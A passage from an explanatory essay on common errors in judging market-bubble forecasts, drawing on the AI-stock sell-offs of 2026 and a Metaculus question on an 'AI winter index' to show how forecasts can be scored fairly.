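**Treating "early" as "right".** Acting on a warning too early can cost an investor money. A saver who followed Shiller's warning and held bills turned $100 into $117, while shares would have turned it into $215. Landoni and Wang recall that the fund manager Julian Robertson correctly foresaw the technology bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before it burst. Michael Burry, who foresaw the American mortgage collapse of 2007, bet against Nvidia and Palantir and wound down his fund in 2025. Nvidia's shares were lower in December 2026 than when he did so, so he may have been right about the price, but his investors could not wait that long.

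**Moving the deadline.** Suppose a commentator gives an 80% chance of a crash every January, and the crash comes in the third year. Their scores are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.44, worse than the 0.24 of somebody who said 20% each time. But the commentator will remember only the third forecast. Manifold's X-date question prevents this by resolving each deadline separately, so the NO for December 2025 stays on the record whatever happens in 2027.

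**It is a mistake to treat any crash as proof of a bubble.** News reports gave several reasons for the falls of 2026. Lee cites competition from a Chinese memory-chip maker for the Korean crash of 28 July, while ABC News' *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026) cites doubts about whether the AI boom can last. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the early-November fall to American voters backing limits on data centres. 凤凰网 adds the sudden departure and return of Nvidia's chief executive. By 4 December investors also put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise the following week at about 95%.

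A growing company's share price can fall sharply when interest rates rise, even if there was no bubble. The $200 share from the opening section pays $4 next year, with growth of 6% and a required return of 8%. If higher interest rates lead investors to require 8.5%, its justified price drops to 4 / (0.085 − 0.06) = $160, a fall of 20%. If investors instead cut their growth forecast to 5.5%, perhaps because OpenAI missed a revenue target, the price also drops to $160.

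The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) has better evidence that AI was the problem on 4 December. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, although the index lost 1.5%. Fear of higher interest rates would normally hurt most shares. This suggests that the prospects of AI companies had worsened, which can lower a share's price even if that price was fair.

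**Treating the absence of a crash as disproof.** An overpriced market can return to reasonable prices without a crash if profits catch up. According to Landoni and Wang, the S&P 500 cost 20 to 25 times its expected earnings in late 2025 and 19 times in mid-October 2026, a multiple slightly below its ten-year average, even though the index had risen. If it was overpriced in 2025, part of the excess had gone by October 2026 without a crash. This is only a possibility, because the ratio of prices to ten years of earnings suggests the opposite.

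**Counting only the warnings that came true** makes forecasters look more skilled than they are. If 200 commentators each picked one of the next ten years at random for a crash, and it came in the sixth year, about 20 would have named the right year, and they would be the ones interviewed. The remedy is to record every warning when it appears, including the dull ones and those about booms that never crashed. Greenwood and colleagues describe one such boom, in which American health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for another three years. Histories of bubbles leave out this boom and anyone who called it a bubble in 1978. *The Economist*'s false alarms far outnumbered real collapses, and a list of famous warnings would leave them out.

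### A question that resolved on a number

In June 2018 Metaculus opened the question *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018). An AI winter is a period when money and interest leave the field. Anthony defined an index and asked for its value at the end of 2021, rather than asking whether a winter would come. The combined forecast of the 79 participants was −0.632, and the question resolved at −0.5 in February 2022.

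The score is a distance, 0.132, so it distinguishes a near miss from a bad one, which a yes-or-no question cannot do. Nobody had to decide whether the field felt like winter or wait for journalists to use the word. Forecasting closed a year before the end of the period, so nobody could improve their record by waiting until the answer was nearly known.

A forecaster could ask the same kind of question about AI shares, such as "How far below its highest close since 1 October 2026 will the basket be at the close on 29 December 2028?" A forecast of 35% would be good if the answer were 38%, but under the 40% rule a fall of 38% would count the same as no fall at all.

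A computed number can miss what people care about. An index of AI activity, for example, could fall only because conferences moved online. People who agree on the number may still disagree about what it means, but not about who forecast it better.
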